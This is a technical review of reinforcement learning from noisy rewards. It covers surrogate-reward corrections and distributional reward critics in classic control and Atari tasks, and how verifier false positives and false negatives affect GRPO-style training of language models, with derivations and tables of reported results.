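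The results at 0.7 are also puzzling. When 70% of the observed rewards are −1, the majority in nearly every list should be −1, so the surrogate should average −1 per step. An agent trained on it should let the pole fall, yet the reported scores are close to those at low noise. The paper does not explain why the estimator still worked.

Averaging rewards can't replace the correction, because it reduces the variance but leaves the bias. When Wang and colleagues smoothed the uncorrected rewards with a sample mean, the deep Q-network still scored only 15.6 at noise 0.7. With both smoothing and the correction, it scored 195.9.

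Wang and colleagues divided Pendulum's continuous rewards, which range from about −16 to 0, into 17 levels and used two algorithms for continuous actions, DDPG and NAF. At noise 0.3, correcting the rewards with estimated error rates raised the average reward from −1.23 to −1.05 for DDPG and from −4.52 to −1.36 for NAF. At noise 0.7, they report results only for known error rates, which raised the average from −8.76 to −1.09 for DDPG and from −7.35 to −2.26 for NAF.

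*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by two of the same researchers and other colleagues, found a smaller benefit in CartPole, using ten seeds and symmetric noise between 0.1 and 0.4. The surrogate's final scores were about level with the uncorrected ones, slightly behind at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and ahead at 0.3 by 192 to 177. The surrogate did speed up learning. At 0.4, the agent got through 126 episodes in 10,000 steps instead of 163, which means the pole stayed up longer. This fits the theory, since noise below 0.5 shrinks CartPole's average reward without changing its sign.

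Wang, Guo and colleagues criticised the earlier estimator as inefficient when there are many states and actions, and warned that errors in the estimated rates can build up over a sequence of decisions. Their alternative, the peer reward, doesn't require error rates. It subtracts a fraction of another observed reward, drawn at random, from each observed reward. The average is still J times the true reward plus a constant, so the ranking of rewards stays the same. With a fraction of 0.2, the agent needed between 85 and 107 episodes, and it learned faster than with the surrogate at every noise level.

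### Atari games

For the Atari games, Wang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method with clipping. They reported average scores for five of the seven games, again uncorrected and with estimated rates:

| Game | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835 → 2,844 | 538 → 1,543 | 495 → 1,618 |
| Carnival | 1,239 → 5,515 | 920 → 4,094 | 380 → 4,529 |
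| Phoenix | 4,609 → 5,669 | 2,600 → 2,589 | 127 → 2,792 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,709 → 2,295 | 1,110 → 1,591 | 492 → 1,917 |
| Seaquest | 849 → 2,334 | 409 → 262 | 0 → 329 |
| Reported average lift | 84.6% | 80.8% | 648.9% |

The correction lost in two cells, both at noise 0.3. The loss on Phoenix was negligible, but Seaquest fell by 36%.

The reported lifts make the gains look more general than they are. They compare the total score over the five games before and after the correction (by this calculation the first figure should be 82.2%), so games with high scores dominate. At noise 0.3, Carnival alone accounts for 70% of the gain, and without it the lift is 29%. Averaging the five games' percentage gains instead would give an even higher figure at noise 0.3, 108%, although the median game gained 43%. At noise 0.7 that average is undefined, because Seaquest's score before the correction was zero.

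The jump in improvement from 80.8% to 648.9% is also weak evidence about the correction, because most of it comes from a weaker baseline. Between noise 0.3 and 0.7, the uncorrected total fell from about 5,580 to 1,490, while the corrected total rose by only 11%.

Chance probably accounts for some of the differences, given three seeds per policy. Estimated rates gave a larger lift than the true rates at noise 0.1 (84.6% against 70.4%) but a smaller one at 0.3 (80.8% against 119.8%). The table also has no scores for training on the true reward, so it can't show how much of the performance lost to noise the correction recovered.

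Wang and colleagues offered another explanation for why estimated rates did better than known ones. On CartPole with slight noise, agents sometimes learned faster from the surrogate than from the true reward. They conjectured that adding noise and then removing its bias makes the agent explore more, but did not test this. Wang, Guo and colleagues saw a similar effect with the peer reward and suggested several possible explanations, including more exploration and a change in the reward's scale that makes learning easier.

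Some independent evidence suggests that noise itself can help. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Chen and colleagues found that PPO scored 2,123 on average with clean rewards and at least about 2,700 with 10% noise and no correction. They too suggested that noise helps exploration. If so, some of the surrogate's advantage over clean rewards may come from the noise rather than the correction.

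### Replacing the lists with a network

Chen and colleagues proposed the Distributional Reward Critic, which keeps the idea of a vote but replaces the lists with a neural network. The network takes the state, the action and the next state as input and predicts the probability of observing each reward level. Because similar inputs give similar predictions, the agent does not have to visit exactly the same state twice.

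The method starts from a confusion matrix adapted to continuous rewards. It divides the range of rewards into intervals of equal length ℓ. If the true reward r lies in interval y, row y of the matrix gives the probability that noise moves it to interval ỹ. The observed reward is then

r̃ = r + ℓ·(ỹ − y)

The noise shifts the reward by a whole number of intervals and keeps its position within the interval. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 in five intervals of length 2, numbered from 0. A reward of 3.4 lies in interval 1, and noise that moves it to interval 4 turns it into 9.4. This model can approximate any noise that stays within the range to within the length of one interval, so more intervals allow a closer approximation.

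To undo the shift, the critic takes the interval ŷ that the network considers most likely and computes

r̂ = r̃ + ℓ·(ŷ − ỹ)

If the network ranks interval 1 first, 9.4 becomes 9.4 + 2 × (1 − 4) = 3.4, which is exactly right. The surrogate is right only on average. The critic never inverts the matrix, so it avoids the large variance that comes with a small determinant. But if the most likely observed interval is not the true one, the critic will repeat the same error.

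Chen and colleagues trained the network with a modified classification loss that gives predictions far from the observed level up to twice the weight. High rewards are rare early in training, so a standard loss lets the network ignore them. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the change raised the average score from 852 to 2,127.

The basic critic doesn't require the matrix, but it requires the range of rewards and the number of intervals. A general version estimates both. To estimate the number of intervals, it trains several critics with different numbers. Their loss rises with the number of intervals until that number matches the noise, then levels off. It takes the range from the 1st and 99th percentiles of rewards in the latest 20 epochs. Both versions still assume that errors are random and that the true level is reported more often than any other level.

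The main comparison used PPO on four simulated robots, with three choices for the number of intervals and four noise levels, for a total of 48 settings with 50 seeds each. The basic critic came first or within 5% of first in 44 settings, compared with 11 for the best rival. That rival, from *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), replaces each reward with a prediction of its average, which leaves any bias in place.

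These robots have too many states for the majority-vote estimator, so Chen and colleagues gave the surrogate method the true confusion matrix. It still often did worse than uncorrected PPO on two of the four robots. With six intervals and noise of 0.3, it scored 920 on HalfCheetah, against 1,552 for uncorrected PPO and 2,334 for the critic. On Hopper, the surrogate and the critic both scored about 2,765, and uncorrected PPO scored 2,484. Chen and colleagues suggested that the surrogate did worse because it uses only the observed reward, so it can't learn from similar states, and because its results depend on a scaling factor that can't be tuned without true rewards. They set the factor to 1.

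The estimator applies to CartPole and Pendulum, and the researchers used the scaling its inventors chose. This version of CartPole has a maximum score of 500, and Pendulum scores are better when they are closer to zero.

| Task and noise | Uncorrected | Surrogate, estimated rates | Surrogate, true rates | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole 0.1 | 394 | 340 | 264 | 455 |
| CartPole 0.2 | 313 | 364 | 382 | 455 |
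| CartPole 0.3 | 278 | 324 | 352 | 435 |
| CartPole 0.4 | 252 | 252 | 228 | 332 |
| Pendulum 0.3 | −157.0 | −154.0 | −147.3 | −146.5 |
| Pendulum 0.5 | −166.4 | −167.8 | −188.4 | −153.8 |
| Pendulum 0.7 | −322.8 | −347.8 | −291.2 | −149.3 |
| Pendulum 0.9 | −786.0 | −942.9 | −1,192.2 | −438.2 |

The standard errors reach 28 on CartPole and 63 on Pendulum, so some of these differences mean little, including the surrogate's small deficit on Pendulum at 0.7. Even so, the case for the surrogate is much weaker with 50 seeds than it was with the original three. With estimated rates, the surrogate clearly helped in perhaps two of the eight rows, and using the true rates did not reliably improve its results.

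The inventors of the rival method ran this comparison, and the noise they used suited their method. They moved a fixed share of rewards to other intervals at random, so the true interval usually remained the most common even at high noise. With six intervals and noise of 0.7, for example, the true interval keeps 30% of the observations and each of the others gets 14% on average. The critic also performed worst in this setting, scoring −3 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,250 when the errors were spread over 16 intervals.

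### Why voting does not carry over to language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. A model that writes several hundred tokens of reasoning will hardly ever produce the same answer twice, so nearly every list would contain only one verdict, and the estimated error rate of the verifier would be zero.

Running a rule-based checker many times on the same answer rarely reveals its errors, because these checkers are usually deterministic. If one rejects 12/36 when the key has 1/3, it will do so every time, and a majority vote will also be wrong. Repeated checks can reveal errors by a flaky test or a language-model judge whose verdicts vary, but only when the correct verdict is the more common one. Grouping rollouts by their final answer has the same problem, because the checker gives every 12/36 the same verdict.

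Treating all answers to a prompt as one state, as is done with adjacent Atari frames, would violate the requirement that the true reward be deterministic. If the policy solves a problem 70% of the time and the verifier is perfect, the majority verdict is 1. The estimator then counts the 30% of answers that are wrong as false negatives and gives ρ1 = 0.3.

A network like the reward critic could generalise across answers that are similar but not identical. But it would still learn from the verifier's verdicts. If the verifier always rejects unreduced fractions, the network will learn to predict rejection for them, and its "corrected" reward will repeat the error.

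Language-model training therefore needs some evidence about correctness other than the verdicts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) applied the same surrogate formula to agents that operate desktop software, but estimated the error rates on separate tasks whose true outcomes they had labelled.

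## What random false positives and false negatives do to GRPO

Without a correction, random errors multiply Dr. GRPO's average update by J. Under GRPO, they also change the standard deviation that scales the advantages, by an amount that depends on how often the policy already succeeds. Rad and colleagues (ICML 2026) derived how this affects the success probability on a single prompt.

### How success changes on one prompt

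In the simplest version of their model, the policy can give one correct answer or one wrong one, and it gives the correct one with probability s. Errors are random, and the group is so large that its mean and standard deviation match those of the policy as a whole. The verifier then accepts a share of the rollouts equal to

q = ρ0 + J·s

Each score is 0 or 1, so the variance of the scores is σ² = q(1 − q), and GRPO turns a score r̃ into the advantage (r̃ − q)/σ. A correct answer has an average score of ρ0 + J, which gives it an average advantage of J(1 − s)/σ. A wrong answer averages ρ0, and its average advantage is −J·s/σ. The gap between them is

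J/σ

With a perfect verifier and s = 0.3, the gap is 2.18. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, q is 0.31, σ is 0.46, and the gap falls to 1.51.

To get from the gap to a speed, suppose that one parameter z, the log-odds of the correct answer, controls the policy. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − s for the correct answer and −s for the wrong one. Weighting each gradient by its average advantage and by how often the policy gives that answer yields the average update to z:

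s·(1 − s)·J(1 − s)/σ + (1 − s)·(−s)·(−J·s/σ) = (J/σ)·s(1 − s)

A small change in z changes s by s(1 − s) times as much. With a learning rate of η and time t counted in updates,

ds/dt = η·(J/σ)·s²(1 − s)²

One factor of s(1 − s) appears because learning requires both correct and wrong answers to compare, and the other because a shift in log-odds barely changes a probability already close to 0 or 1.

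Rad and colleagues sort a language model's answers into modes, which are recurring ways of approaching the problem. This adds a factor to the equation, equal to the sum of the squared shares of the correct modes among correct answers plus the same sum for the wrong modes among wrong answers. The factor is 2 with one mode of each kind and 0.5 with four equally common modes of each kind, so a policy whose answers are spread over many modes learns more slowly. As long as J is positive, the most common correct mode also displaces the other correct ones while the wrong modes become more equally common, and noise changes only how fast this happens.

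### Three regimes

For any s strictly between 0 and 1, J is the only quantity in the equation that can be zero or negative. Its sign therefore decides what training does:

- If J > 0, success rises towards 1.
- If J = 0, the average update is zero and success has no tendency to move either way.
- If J < 0, success falls towards 0.

(A policy with s exactly 0 stays there whatever J is, because it never samples a correct answer that training could reinforce.)

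Rad and colleagues sum up the case of positive J as "rate, not fate": noise changes how long training takes, but not where it ends. The speed with a noisy verifier, as a fraction of the speed with a perfect one, is

J·√(s(1 − s)/(q(1 − q)))

This is exactly J when s = 0.5 and the two error rates are equal, and for prompts of medium difficulty it is usually close to J. With J = 0.5, such a prompt needs about twice as many updates. (The paper's own equation for this ratio is upside down. It makes the ratio proportional to 1/J, although the sentence after it correctly gives twice as many steps for J = 0.5.)

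Noise hardly changes which prompts the policy learns from fastest. With a perfect verifier, learning is fastest at s = 0.5. At J = 0.8, this peak moves to about 0.53 if all the errors are false positives and to about 0.47 if they are all false negatives.

To test the regimes, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They treated unit test results as correct and flipped them at random with chosen probabilities. They trained on 10,239 problems for 1,410 updates, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times and measured what share of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

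| J | ρ0 | ρ1 | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The model improved in every setting where J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative, so the boundary is where the theory predicts.

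The equation correctly predicts that the model gets worse at J = −0.1, but it badly underestimates how fast. At a success probability of 12.8%, it predicts that the model unlearns about fifteen times more slowly than it learns from a perfect verifier. In fact, the model lost 12.6 points in the time that clean training took to gain 8. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers, which run into the length limit and automatically score zero, lowering the effective J further.

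The runs also can't show that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same performance, because they stopped while their curves were still far apart. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the curves only as consistent with a common end point. With a fixed budget, slower learning means a worse final model.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation closes the gap. In runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the gap persisted as the number of rollouts per prompt rose. But extra rollouts mainly make each update less random, whereas the equation predicts that noisy training catches up when the extra computation is used for more updates.

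### Whether false positives or false negatives cost more

Two verifiers with the same J can have very different values of σ, and so very different gaps. These are the gaps at J = 0.8 for three mixtures of errors, next to those of a perfect verifier:

| Success probability s | No errors | All false positives (ρ0 = 0.2) | Half of each (ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.1) | All false negatives (ρ1 = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
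| 0.01 | 10.05 | 1.97 | 2.58 | 8.98 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 1.78 | 2.08 | 2.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.60 | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 2.95 | 2.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.99 | 10.05 | 8.98 | 2.58 | 1.97 |

On a prompt that the policy almost always fails, false positives remove four fifths of the gap and false negatives remove about a tenth. These proportions are swapped on a prompt that the policy almost always solves.

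The reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Take 1,000 answers to the hard prompt, of which 10 are correct. A perfect verifier accepts those 10. Accepted answers are so rare that the standard deviation is only 0.10, which gives each one an advantage of almost 10. A verifier with ρ0 = 0.2 accepts the same 10 answers along with 198 wrong ones. The standard deviation rises to 0.41, and every accepted answer, right or wrong, gets an advantage of 1.95. A verifier with ρ1 = 0.2 accepts 8 of the 10 correct answers and no wrong ones. Accepted answers are still rare, so each gets an advantage of about 11.

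When s = 0.99, failures are rare. False negatives add 198 mistaken rejections to the 10 real failures, while false positives hide only two of those failures. In both cases, the more harmful errors are the ones that wrongly give the rarer verdict.

Dr. GRPO has no such asymmetry because it doesn't divide by σ, so the gap is J in every noisy column and 1 for a perfect verifier. In GRPO, false positives remove the extra weight on very hard prompts, and false negatives remove it on very easy ones. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that this noise can also help. It keeps σ away from zero, which can keep the penalty term in their guarantee of policy improvement from exploding on extreme prompts.

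Adding up the time that the equation requires shows what the asymmetry costs over a stretch of training. These are the times at J = 0.8, as multiples of the time with a perfect verifier:

| Stretch of training | All false positives | All false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 50% success | 2.9 | 1.13 |
| From 10% to 50% | 1.5 | 1.16 |
| From 50% to 90% | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| From 10% to 90% | 1.32 | 1.32 |

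For a prompt whose success rate rises from 10% to 90%, the mixture of false positives and false negatives makes no difference. Which error does more harm depends on where training starts and stops. False positives do most of the harm when a model starts on very hard problems and never masters them, while false negatives do most of the harm when it is improving skills it already has.

Rad and colleagues' result on how errors decay late in training is an extreme case of the same asymmetry. Let p = 1 − s be the probability of a wrong answer. When p is small and ρ1 is above zero, mistaken rejections keep σ near √(ρ1(1 − ρ1)), so progress is proportional to p² and p shrinks as 1/t. If ρ1 = 0, σ shrinks as √(J·p), so progress is proportional to p^1.5 and p shrinks as 1/t². Cutting the remaining errors tenfold takes ten times as many updates in the first case and about three times as many in the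 second. False positives don't change the exponent of t.

Early in training, the time a very hard prompt needs to start improving grows as one over its initial success probability if there are false positives, but only as one over the square root of that probability if there are none. Halving the initial success probability therefore doubles this time when the false positive rate ρ0 is above zero, and lengthens it by only about 40% when ρ0 is zero.

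This explains the two coding runs with J = 0.3, in which false negatives did less harm than false positives. At a success probability of 12.8%, the gap is 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when all are false positives. The paper instead links the difference to the late decay, which can't be right because that result applies to policies that are almost always correct, and these models solved at most a fifth of the problems. The late-decay result also implies that the run without false negatives should have done better, but it did worse.

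Other runs differ on which type of error does more harm. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with GRPO lost an average of 1.6 points across six benchmarks when 10% of wrong answers were accepted, but only 0.6 points when 10% of correct answers were rejected. In the GSM8K runs, by contrast, accuracy fell faster under false negatives. GSM8K is easy by current standards, so more of its prompts may have been close to mastered, and the theoretical model would predict this result if they were.

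### What the large-group model leaves out

The most extreme numbers above depend on large groups, but real groups are small. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) points out that when GRPO normalises each small group separately, equal average rewards need not give equal average advantages.

For scores of 0 and 1, the exact gap for any group size is not hard to find. Let d be the standard deviation of a group's scores. Multiplying each advantage in a group by its score and averaging the results gives exactly d, and the advantages themselves average to zero. Together these facts fix the average advantage of an accepted answer at E[d]/q and that of a rejected one at −E[d]/(1 − q), where E[d] is the average of d over many groups. A correct answer is more likely than a wrong one to be accepted, by J, so the gap between correct and wrong answers is

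J·E[d]/(q(1 − q))

In a very large group d equals σ, and the formula reduces to J/σ. In a small group d is lower on average, and no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. At s = 0.01 and J = 0.8 the gaps are:

| Group size | No errors | All false positives | All false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| 64 | 6.74 | 1.95 | 5.56 |
| Unlimited | 10.05 | 1.97 | 8.98 |

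With eight rollouts, false positives are still worse on the hard prompt, but the gap they leave is only 20% smaller than the one false negatives leave, rather than 78% smaller. In the coding runs with J = 0.3, which used groups of eight, the predicted gaps become 0.75 and 0.60 instead of 1.56 and 0.68. The differences expected with small groups are therefore much smaller than those in the large-group table.

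False negatives also leave more groups without an update, which the averages do not show. With a perfect verifier and s = 0.1, 43% of groups of eight contain no accepted answer and so produce no update. A false-negative rate of 0.2 raises this to 51%. *TinyV* (2025) observed the effect in a training run with eight rollouts per prompt. It used a language model to find correct answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. Relabelling those answers reduced the share of prompts on which every rollout counted as wrong, with the largest reduction early in training.

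False positives cause the opposite problem by changing the model even on prompts it never solves. A perfect verifier would reject every answer to such a prompt, and the model wouldn't change. With a false positive rate of ρ0 = 0.2, about 83% of groups of eight contain both accepted and rejected answers, and each of these groups makes some wrong answers more likely at the expense of others. These updates cancel on average, so they don't appear in the equation, but each one still changes the model.

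Small groups cause random changes during training even when the verifier makes no errors. Rad and colleagues compare these changes to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The size of the changes is proportional to one over the square root of the group size. At J = 0 the average update is zero, but these random changes remain, so an individual run can still gain or lose a little.

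**Errors that rollouts share.** The derivation assumes that the verifier errs independently on each rollout. Plesner and colleagues analysed the opposite extreme, in which one random draw decides whether the verifier rejects all the correct answers in a group and another decides whether it accepts all the wrong ones. With probability (1 − ρ0)(1 − ρ1), neither happens and the advantages are right. With probability ρ0·ρ1, both happen and every advantage has the wrong sign. Otherwise, only one happens, so all the scores are equal and the group yields no update.

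When errors affect a whole group at once, the average advantage is exactly J times the clean one, and swapping the two error rates doesn't change it. At s = 0.01 and J = 0.8, a large group would have a gap of 8.04 with either kind of error, instead of 1.97 with only false positives or 8.98 with only false negatives. False positives thus do damage on hard prompts because they are scattered among the rollouts, where they outnumber the rare successes. A verifier whose mistakes affect a whole group at once would do less harm on these prompts than one would expect from its ρ0.

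The average effect of the noise doesn't fully describe it. A single draw that reverses all the verdicts in a group with probability p has the same average effect as two separate draws with probability p each, but twice the variance.

**Clipping and shared parameters.** Rad and colleagues show that clipping doesn't affect the leading term of their equation when updates are small compared with the clipping thresholds. Plesner and colleagues caution that once clipping takes effect, multiplying the advantages by J no longer multiplies the gradient by J. The equation also treats each prompt as if it had its own parameters. In a language model, all prompts share the same parameters, so noise on one prompt affects the others, and progress on easy prompts can raise success on hard ones. The equation also assumes constant error rates, but systematic errors can make that assumption false.

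### Why a KL penalty changes the end point

El Mansouri and colleagues' proof that noise lowers the final success probability under a fixed KL penalty seems to contradict "rate, not fate".

Their model of training works in rounds. Each round finds the policy with the best possible balance between average GRPO advantage and β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. That policy takes the reference policy's probabilities, multiplies each by the exponential of the answer's average advantage divided by β, and rescales them to add up to one. The odds of a correct answer therefore depend on the gap:

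s_new/(1 − s_new) = s_ref/(1 − s_ref) · exp(J/(β·σ))

Here s_ref is the reference policy's success probability, and σ is computed from the previous round's policy. The paper adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Errors reduce J/σ at every value of s, so each round ends with a lower success probability than it would with a perfect verifier. As long as J is positive, the exponent is too, so the policy still does better than the reference.

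Suppose the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time and β is 1. With a perfect verifier, the success rate rises from 0.20 to 0.75 in the first round, then falls to 0.72 and 0.70, and settles at about 0.68. With a noisy verifier (ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2), it rises to 0.56, then falls to 0.50, and settles at about 0.505. More rounds would not close this gap of roughly 18 percentage points.

(The proof treats each version as having a single end point. With these numbers the clean version has another one close to 1, but only a policy that starts above about 0.93 reaches it. For training that starts from the reference policy, the conclusion stands.)

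Without a penalty, even a weak push towards correct answers eventually brings the success rate close to 1. With a penalty, the pull back to the reference policy grows with the distance in log-odds, so a weaker push leaves the policy closer to the reference. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers in the same way in their survey.

Rad and colleagues' equation also behaves like this once they add a KL term. For positive J, the success rate settles between the reference level and 1, at a point that depends on J. At J = 0, it stays at the reference level. For negative J, it falls below that level, but the penalty keeps it from collapsing to zero. Their equilibrium condition has an extra factor of s(1 − s) because they model the penalty's effect differently, so it gives different numbers from the recursion.

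For the same reference policy and error rates, the recursion settles at these values as β falls to the 0.04 of *DeepSeekMath*:

| β | Perfect verifier | ρ0 = 0.1, ρ1 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | above 0.999 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | above 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 0.04 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The recursion assumes that each round fully optimizes its objective, but a real run takes small steps and may stop long before the penalty balances the reward. A noisy run that ends below a clean one may therefore just need more training steps.

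Where the penalty limits training, multiplying β by J only approximately corrects GRPO, because the errors also change σ. In the example with β = 1, bringing the end point back to 0.68 requires a β of about 0.66, whereas multiplying by J gives 0.7. Replacing the observed rewards with surrogate rewards would not help by itself, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the rescaling.

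## Applying the correction in language-model training

GRPO rescales each group's rewards before using them, which undoes the surrogate correction. For example, if a group has observed rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 and the verifier has ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.3, the surrogate rewards are 1.5, −0.167, −0.167 and 1.5. Their mean is 0.667 and each reward is 0.833 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.833.

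| | Advantages from observed rewards | Advantages from surrogate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±1 | ±1 |
| Dr. GRPO | ±0.5 | ±0.83 |

### What normalisation cancels

With two reward levels and constant error rates, the surrogate multiplies the observed reward by 1/J and shifts it by −ρ0/J. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves that GRPO's advantages stay the same under any shift and any positive factor, even if both differ from group to group. *SetGRPO* (2026) checked this on stored groups of answers, and the training coefficients did not change systematically under four such transformations. (GRPO code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so the cancellation is not perfectly exact.)

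A trainer who uses GRPO without a KL penalty, as Rad and colleagues did, would therefore get the same run with the surrogate as without it. The same is true with a KL penalty, because the surrogate leaves the advantages unchanged. However, as El Mansouri and colleagues point out, the sign of the factor still matters. If the designer's estimate of J is negative, every advantage changes sign.

The cancellation depends on the reward having two levels, because any function of a binary verdict is a multiple of it plus a constant. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that centring and standardising remove only changes of this form. The surrogate for the grader that times out turns rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 5, a change that does not have this form. In a group with one answer at each level, GRPO's advantages go from −1.22, 0 and +1.22 to −0.93, −0.46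 and +1.39. Training therefore discourages the partial solution, which was previously neutral.

The surrogate also has an effect if the reward includes something besides the verdict, such as a bonus of 0.2 for good formatting. With J = 0.6, the surrogate widens the difference between acceptance and rejection from 1 to 1.67 but leaves the bonus at 0.2, so formatting counts for less relative to the verdict. In both cases the correction changes the relative sizes of the reward differences within a group, which normalisation can't undo.

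### Estimating the clean variance

El Mansouri and colleagues, who first posted their paper in October 2025, wanted a correction that works in GRPO with binary rewards. They keep the surrogate but divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect verifier's rewards would have. Its square, Z, comes from rearranging the earlier formula for the surrogate's variance:

Z = V − r̄·ρ1(1 − ρ1)/J² − (1 − r̄)·ρ0(1 − ρ0)/J²

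Here r̄, the mean of the group's surrogate rewards, estimates the success probability s, and V is the sample variance of those rewards, with G − 1 in the denominator. On average, Z equals s(1 − s), the variance of the true rewards. The corrected advantage is (r̂ᵢ − r̄)/√Z. Omitting the division by √Z gives the corrected version of Dr. GRPO, whose average update exactly matches the one from clean rewards.

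In the example group, V is 0.926 and r̄ is 0.667. Subtracting the two error terms, 0.389 and 0.083, from V leaves Z = 0.454. The square root of Z is 0.67, so the advantages become ±1.24.

No binary reward has a true variance above 0.25, so an estimate of 0.45 is impossible as a description of the prompt. Z is right only as an average over many groups, and four verdicts say little about a variance. The other mixed groups of four show how erratic it can be:

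| Accepted | Z | GRPO advantage (accepted, rejected) | Advantage with √Z (accepted, rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.36 | +1.73, −0.58 | +2.08, −0.69 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.45 | +1, −1 | +1.24, −1.24 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.08 | +0.58, −1.73 | +1.44, −4.33 |

In the last row, three acceptances out of four give an estimated success probability of 1.08, so the one rejection is quite likely a mistake. The correction still makes the penalty for that rejection two and a half times as large.

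With five answers and four acceptances, Z is −0.08, which has no real square root. The algorithm replaces such values with a small positive floor, which then determines the size of the advantages. With a floor of 0.01, the rejected answer would receive an advantage of −13.3. Four acceptances out of five also give a negative Z at the error rates of AceMath-7B-RM (ρ0 = 0.020 and ρ1 = 0.392). At those rates, about one group in eight has four acceptances on a prompt that the policy solves 75% of the time. El Mansouri and colleagues used groups of five. They also capped the length of each gradient at 1, which limits the effect of any one such group.

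For a fixed group size and one pair of rates, Z depends only on how many answers the verifier accepted, so the method is GRPO with an extra multiplier set by that number. In very large groups, the multiplier at ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.3 is 1.6 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 2.6 at a success probability of 5%, and 3.6 at 95%. The multiplier restores the extra weight that GRPO gives very hard and very easy prompts when the verifier is perfect, which is lost when the verifier is noisy. A trainer may not want this weight, since Dr. GRPO was designed partly to remove it.

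### The experiments with known and estimated rates

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped correct verdicts at known rates. They trained for ten epochs on GSM8K with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of one in a million, and they left out the usual clipping of probability ratios. These are the accuracies in per cent under Dr. GRPO, without and with the correction:

| ρ0, ρ1 | J | Qwen3-0.6B (clean rewards: 74.3) | Llama-3.2-1B (clean rewards: 65.7) |
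|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 → 71.8 | 60.1 → 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 59.8 → 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 53.0 → 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 → 68.3 | 50.2 → 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 → 56.3 | 35.0 → 38.5 |

They repeated two of the noise levels with three larger models on MATH, a harder set of competition problems:

| Model | Clean rewards | ρ0 = 0.1, ρ1 = 0.2 | ρ0 = 0.3, ρ1 = 0.4 |
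|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9 | 39.7 → 43.3 | 34.2 → 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8 | 51.0 → 51.7 | 52.6 → 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2 | 39.5 → 45.2 | 24.9 → 31.6 |

The more realistic experiments replaced the artificial noise with pretrained reward models, whose scores the researchers turned into 1 if positive and 0 if negative. They estimated one pair of error rates for each reward model on held-out examples. Llama3.1-8B-ORM had ρ0 = 0.216 and ρ1 = 0.324, which gives J = 0.46, and AceMath-7B-RM had J = 0.59. For programs from the APPS benchmark they used RM-Mistral-7B, with J = 0.24. All of these results are again for Dr. GRPO:

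| Task and reward model | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 9.0 → 10.5 | 8.6 → 8.7 |

The largest gain with a real reward model is 6.7 points, and the smallest is about five more solved problems out of 3,765.

Every one of these 22 comparisons favours the correction. So do three more under GRPO with √Z. Chance alone would hardly produce such a record, even though the runs shared their random seeds and so were not independent. But the individual gains are harder to trust, because each figure comes from a single run, and the GRPO experiments happen to include a check on how much single runs vary:

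| Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K under GRPO | No correction | Surrogate only | Surrogate and √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped verdicts (ρ0 = 0.2, ρ1 = 0.1) | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

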